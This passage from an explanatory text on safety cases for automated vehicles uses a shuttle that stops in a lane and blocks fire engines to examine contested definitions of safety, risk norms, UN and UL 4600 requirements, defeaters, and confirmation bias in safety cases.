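The definition treats a shuttle stopped in its lane as safe, even on the rails where the lane crosses the tram line. A reviewer who follows the arrows in the argument will not find this mistake, because the tests show that the shuttle stops and the context defines stopping as safe. More successful test stops would not reveal it either.

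Definitions for the learned detector can cause the same problem. If the context defines a pedestrian as "any figure that the labellers marked as a person", every claim about the detector's miss rate implicitly excludes anyone the labellers overlooked, such as children in prams.

A route map or a unit of measurement still belongs in context. An entry should be a goal instead if an informed opponent would object to it and the main claim could fail if the opponent were right.

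### What the parties disagree about

Suppose the shuttle's operator says that stopping in the lane on the hospital road is safe, and the local fire service disagrees. Part of the difficulty is that both want safety. Nolte and colleagues call "safety" and "risk" open signifiers, words that people can seem to agree on while meaning different things. They found that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles both define when a risk is unreasonable, but neither defines risk or safety.

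It helps to establish what exactly the parties contest:

| Contested point | Operator | Fire service | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which losses count | Injuries in collisions | Also the harm from a late fire engine | A loss list that both sign before anyone calculates |
| Whose risk counts | Passengers and nearby road users | Also people waiting for help elsewhere | A rule on shifting risk from one group to another |
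| The threshold | 20 injuries per million stops | No stops on this road | A decision by a public authority |
| The time horizon | The average over a year | The hours when crews are busiest | A statement of the conditions in which the limit applies |
| The reading of a standard | A stable stop with the brake on is enough | The stop must also be in a safe place | A written ruling from the approval authority |

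Published documents differ on what safety covers. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) limits safety to preventing harm to people. Under that definition, a dented bumper is not a safety matter, but the death of a patient because an ambulance came late arguably is. Other researchers use one framework for both injuries and lesser traffic incidents, such as forcing another driver into an emergency manoeuvre.

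Koopman and Widen (2024) discuss whose risk counts in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They cite an example by the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated vehicles that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, although they save 900 lives overall. They also cite a European Commission report that recommends against raising the risk for any category of road user, even if total risk falls.

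Proposed safety thresholds vary widely. Koopman and Widen mention a report's proposal to deploy automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They contrast it with research in which people considered vehicles tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broadly acceptable only if they were a hundred times as safe. The time horizon also matters, because some people would accept more deaths now if that brought a much safer technology sooner. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial because today's road users would bear the risk for the benefit of future ones.

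Disputes over wording can persist even after regulators try to clarify a rule. The draft UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic. Under a clarification in a British proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, vehicles may still slow for traffic lights or wait at a turn. These examples cover only ordinary driving, so the operator and the fire service could both accept them and still disagree about whether a 15-minute standstill is unreasonable.

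More data can settle how long a recovery takes, but not whether a late fire engine belongs on the list of losses. If the fire service objects that it does, another month of test drives will not resolve the disagreement.

### Parity with a human driver

Many developers would set the threshold by comparison with human drivers, but the comparison needs a baseline. Koopman and Widen point out that the average human-driven car is older, has fewer safety features and is driven in snow, at twilight and on dangerous rural roads. Some human drivers are drunk. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A vehicle that drives only on the safest type could look much safer than the average without driving any better.

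Differences in equipment can also distort the comparison. Suppose a new vehicle has automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack, but its automated driver is slightly worse than a person driving the same vehicle. The new vehicle may still be safer than the average car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the braking system's benefit hides the harm the automated driver adds. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature in which the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off.

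Deaths are also too rare to test for quickly. Koopman and Widen give a US rate of about one death per 74 million miles. By the rule of three used earlier, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle has a lower death rate takes about 222 million miles without a death. One shuttle running 3,000 hours a year at an average of 15 km/h would need nearly 8,000 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, so their rate can be measured sooner, but predicting deaths from them is uncertain. One faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet.

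The human equivalent of a fallback stop is hard to identify. A driver whose car breaks down in front of a fire engine can let it roll onto the pavement, wave the engine past or ask bystanders to push, but an empty shuttle can do none of these. Another British proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would address part of this gap by requiring vehicles to have a strategy for responding to instructions such as "move out of the way". Manufacturers could meet this requirement through a remote operator or by letting a police officer or other road safety agent drive the vehicle.

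### A quantitative risk norm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, set limits on outcomes directly. The developers first define classes of consequences, from damaged bodywork to death, and give each class a maximum frequency. They then sort all possible incidents into types and estimate how often each type leads to each consequence. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is the frequency with which incident type *k* causes consequence *j*, and *F*(*j*) is the limit for that consequence, the system meets the norm when

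Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*) < *F*(*j*) for every class *j*

The limits apply separately, so fewer deaths cannot compensate for too many serious injuries. For the shuttle, suppose that one emergency vehicle an hour uses the hospital road and that half of those that meet a stopped shuttle cannot get past. Suppose also that every fallback stop takes place in the lane there. One stop every 20 hours makes 50,000 stops per million operating hours. With the injury risks from the comparison of stopping places, the result is:

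| Consequence | Limit per million hours | Recovery in 3 minutes on average | Recovery in 15 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is injured because of the stop | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| An emergency vehicle has to wait | 2,000 | 1,250 | 6,250 |

*All figures are invented.*

The lane stop meets both limits if recovery takes 3 minutes and neither if it takes 15 minutes. Checking each limit separately avoids having to decide how many delayed fire engines equal one injury.

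Warg and colleagues argue that their method also makes it easier to show completeness. A list of hazardous situations never ends, but a classification of incidents is complete by definition if every conceivable incident falls into exactly one type. Gyllenhammar and colleagues add that a type called "other" can hold any remaining incidents. The advantage is real but smaller than it seems, because the team may have no idea how often the incidents under "other" occur.

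The method does not supply the limits. Warg and colleagues write that how safe automated driving must be remains an open question. They expect society and customers to set a political limit on what is acceptable, and the state of the art in industry and research to limit what a developer may claim.

### Criteria beyond net risk

Koopman and Widen argue that no single total can show that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe. They would require the vehicle to meet six criteria at once:

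- It causes no more harm than a human driver in comparable conditions.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.
- It does not drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person.
- It conforms to the industry's safety standards.
- It meets regulators' requirements for specific features as well as overall.
- It raises no unacceptable ethical or equity problems.

They use deliberately extreme cases to show why the additional criteria are needed. In one, automated vehicles halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining deaths happen because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. A manufacturer could hardly defend either result by citing the overall reduction in deaths.

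The drawback of six criteria is that a vehicle can fail in six ways. Those who favour early deployment argue that if the vehicles reduce deaths, more people die with each year of delay. This argument has some force for a large fleet of proven vehicles, but it is much weaker for a new vehicle, because its developers cannot yet know that total deaths will fall.

Stopping in the lane may protect the passengers of a shuttle with a broken camera, but it can shift some of the risk to people waiting for a fire engine that the shuttle blocks. The best choice for the shuttle is probably a risk norm with separate classes for the groups affected, together with the criteria that cannot be expressed as a frequency, such as obeying traffic rules. Comparison with human drivers can then help check whether the limits are plausible.

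### What UL 4600 and the UN rules require

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is built around a safety case. It lists topics the argument has to address, and requires independent assessment and indicators that show whether the claims still hold in service. It does not prescribe a design or set a general pass mark for acceptable risk, so a developer has to choose and defend a limit.

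The UN rules of June 2026 take a similar approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and are at least as safe as a competent human driver. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

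These rules appear in a UN regulation and a parallel global technical regulation. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN regulation, and a designated assessor may do so under the global technical regulation. The law firm Sidley adds in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

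The UN regulation is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*).

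Manufacturers will have to work out much of the safety threshold themselves. Under proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the "competent and careful human driver" is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. No approach is preferred in advance. Two companies could therefore choose different baselines, and a reader would find the difference only if each company justified its choice in its safety case.

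Making that choice a goal may make assessors more likely to test it. A European Commission proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would let them use the claims in a safety case to select scenarios for their own confirmatory tests. They could test a claim that lane stops are safe for 5 minutes, but might overlook the same statement in a context box.

Outside scrutiny will vary by country. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and regulators mostly intervene afterwards. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" under this system. It asked for independent assessment, and for measurable criteria to back up the comparison with a hypothetical human driver, because it considers that comparison insufficient by itself. It also wants incident reports to state whether the vehicle went to a minimal risk condition,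 whether it had remote help, and how many miles were driven, since crash counts mean little without the mileage.

### Making the definition a claim

A team can defend its definition of a safe state in six steps:

1. Turn the definition into a goal with its own evidence.
2. Write down the rival definitions and who holds them.
3. Work out whether the main conclusion survives under each rival.
4. Record every objection as a defeater.
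5. Name the person or body that decides what evidence cannot settle.
6. Choose measurements from the field that will reopen the question, and set their limits in advance.

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of the safety case, and whoever records it should specify which part. The fire service could challenge the claim that lane stops are safe by reporting that a shuttle held up a fire engine for 9 minutes in May. It could challenge a piece of evidence by objecting that the recovery log covers only the summer. It could also challenge an inference. If a technician stood beside the road during every test stop, the tests are evidence that the shuttle stops, but not of how soon anyone would come to move it.

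Each defeater needs an owner and a status, such as open, answered or accepted as a remaining doubt. The team may answer a defeater with evidence but should not delete it, because the next reviewer may find the answer unconvincing. Research on such weaknesses is growing. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) describes a systematic review that classifies "assurance weakeners", such as missing evidence and logical fallacies, and ways to manage them. Reviewers can use such a classification to remember what to look for, but it won't include local facts, such as fire engines using the hospital road.

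### The dispute over the lane stop

The operator's figure of 3 minutes comes from ordinary days. A remote operator resolves nine out of ten stops in 2 minutes. For the tenth, a technician now stationed at the hospital needs 12 minutes, instead of the hour assumed earlier:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 minutes

The fire service is thinking of a power cut like the one that stranded robotaxis in San Francisco. It expects half of the stops to need the technician, who has several shuttles to attend to and takes 28 minutes:

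0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 28 = 15 minutes

Both parties' arithmetic is correct. With the earlier figures, lane stops cause 7.5 injuries per million if they average 3 minutes and 31.5 if they average 15. The limit is 20 per million, so lane stops meet it only if they average less than about 9 minutes.

The fire service also wants to count the harm from delays. With one emergency vehicle an hour, a stop of *t* minutes meets *t*/60 vehicles on average. Half of them cannot pass, and each of those waits for half of the stop on average. The expected delay per stop is

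*t*/60 × 1/2 × *t*/2 = *t*²/240 minutes

The average delay to emergency crews grows with the square of the stop's duration, from one second for a 2-minute stop to more than 3 minutes for a 28-minute stop, so long stops cause nearly all of the total delay. If each minute of delay seriously harms someone in 1 of 100,000 cases, the delays add 0.8 cases of serious harm per million stops on ordinary days and 16.4 in a power cut.

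The team can now test the conclusion under rival definitions. The middle column uses 7.8 minutes, the average from before the technician moved to the hospital.

| Definition of a safe stop | 3 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 injuries per million stops | Safe (7.5) | Safe (17.1) | Not safe (31.5) |
| The same limit, including harm from delayed crews | Safe (8.3) | Not safe (32.3) | Not safe (47.9) |
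| No riskier than a stop on the shoulder | Safe (7.5 against 13.3) | Not safe (17.1 against 13.8) | Not safe (31.5 against 14.5) |
| Stable and stopped, the operator's reading of SAE J3016 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Acceptable to all stakeholders | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe |

*Figures are cases of harm per million stops.*

The last definition follows Zhou and Chen, who describe safe states in STPA as those that stakeholders accept, so it gives the fire service a veto. The operator's reading of J3016 gives the operator a veto, but Kröger and Brettin reject that reading because a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. Neither definition depends on how long the shuttle stays where it stopped, so neither would give the operator a reason to station a technician nearby.

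The three definitions that compare risks agree when the recovery time is 3 minutes and when it is 15, so at those values the parties can stop arguing about which losses count and concentrate on the recovery time. At 7.8 minutes the choice of losses matters, because counting delayed crews changes the stop's classification from safe to unsafe.

The operator and the fire service can still disagree even if they accept every figure. Suppose 2% of stops happen during power cuts. The average over the year, including delays, is then about 9 cases of harm per million stops, well below the limit. The operator can use this average to argue that lane stops are safe, while the fire service can object that they are unsafe during power cuts, when safety matters most. Gyllenhammar and colleagues note that acceptable safety may include limits on the risk in specific situations as well as on the total. Someone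 therefore has to decide how this limit applies, and in this example the city's transport authority decides that it applies in every foreseeable condition, including power cuts.

The operator responds with a narrower claim: lane stops are safe if recovery takes at most 5 minutes on average and never more than 30. The cap is necessary because a few very long stops could cause large delays without raising the average much. If no stop exceeds 30 minutes, *t*² is never more than 30*t*, so the average of *t*² is at most 150. The total is then at most

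1.5 + 2 × 5 + 150/24 ≈ 17.8

cases of harm per million stops. In a power cut, the shuttles finish their trips and wait at the station.

The revised argument reads:

- G1: The shuttle is acceptably safe after every fallback stop.
  - Context: The route map, and the loss list with L-3 extended to late fire crews.
  - Strategy: Argue that the definition of a safe stop is right and that the shuttle and its operator meet it.
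    - G2: A lane stop outside the excluded places poses no unreasonable risk if recovery takes at most 5 minutes on average and never more than 30.
      - G2a: Such stops cause at most 20 cases of harm per million.
        - Solution: Recovery logs, traffic counts and the risk calculation.
      - G2b: This limit is acceptable, and it applies in every foreseeable condition.
        - Solution: The transport authority's signed decision, with the fire service's dissent attached.
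      - G2c: The conclusion holds under the rival definitions, or there are good reasons to reject them.
        - Solution: The comparison of definitions, with the team's reasons.
    - G3: After every fault in the team's list, the shuttle reaches a stop that meets the definition.
      - Solution: The 1,000 test stops, with a check of each position.
    - G4: The operator suspends the service when it cannot expect to meet the recovery times.
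      - Solution: The report on a power-cut drill.
  - Defeater against G2: Recovery takes 15 minutes on average in a power cut. Status: answered by G4.
  - Defeater against the recovery logs: They cover only the summer. Status: open until March.
  - Defeater against G2b: The fire service accepts no stop on the hospital road. Status: accepted as a remaining doubt, for review after six months.

The old tests remain, but they now support only G3. The loss list can stay in the context because the operator, the city and the fire service have all signed it. If one of them withdrew, the list would need its own goal.

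G4 may cause patients to miss appointments during a power cut (L-4). The team should record this too, or a later manager may drop the suspension without realising that G2 depends on it.

Finally, the team sets the indicators that reopen the question:

| Indicator | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Average recovery time over 30 days | 4 minutes | Recalculate the risk before it reaches 5 minutes |
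| Longest single stop | 30 minutes | Treat G2 as unsupported until the team has found the cause |
| Emergency vehicles that had to wait | One per 500 operating hours | Review the definition with the fire service |
| Fallback stops | One per 20 operating hours | Recalculate the acceptable risk per stop |

The team should check the last limit after each retraining. The fire service should keep its own count of delays, since its crews will notice some that the operator never logs.

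### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A team that sets out to show that its shuttle is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is, because people tend to notice facts that support what they already believe and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She would rather have analysts try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

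A British accident shows how this can happen. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the safety case had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. The assumption worked much like a definition in the context, except that nobody had written it down.

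Supporters of safety cases can reply that a written argument makes its assumptions open to criticism, while test reports hide them. They can also build the search for counter-evidence into the method by recording defeaters (possible objections to the argument) and using reviewers who do not report to the developer. This reply is persuasive only if the reviewers have time and some power to reject the safety case. Reviewers should be suspicious of a log in which the team closed every defeater within a day, because the team may have recorded weak objections that it already knew how to answer.

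Neither the accident nor the reply shows how large the bias is. The Nimrod inquiry examined one bad safety case, and it does not show whether a different method would have found the fault. Leveson herself complained that nobody had carefully compared safety cases with other approaches to certification. The objection about bias rests largely on psychology and on accidents like this one.

Researchers could test this directly by planting ten flaws in the shuttle's safety case, including the definition that allows a stop on the rails, and giving it to 40 experienced engineers. Half would judge whether the case justifies operation, and the other half would look for ways a stopped shuttle could hurt someone. If the second group found many more of the planted flaws without raising many more false objections, authorities would have good reason to change the question they ask their reviewers.
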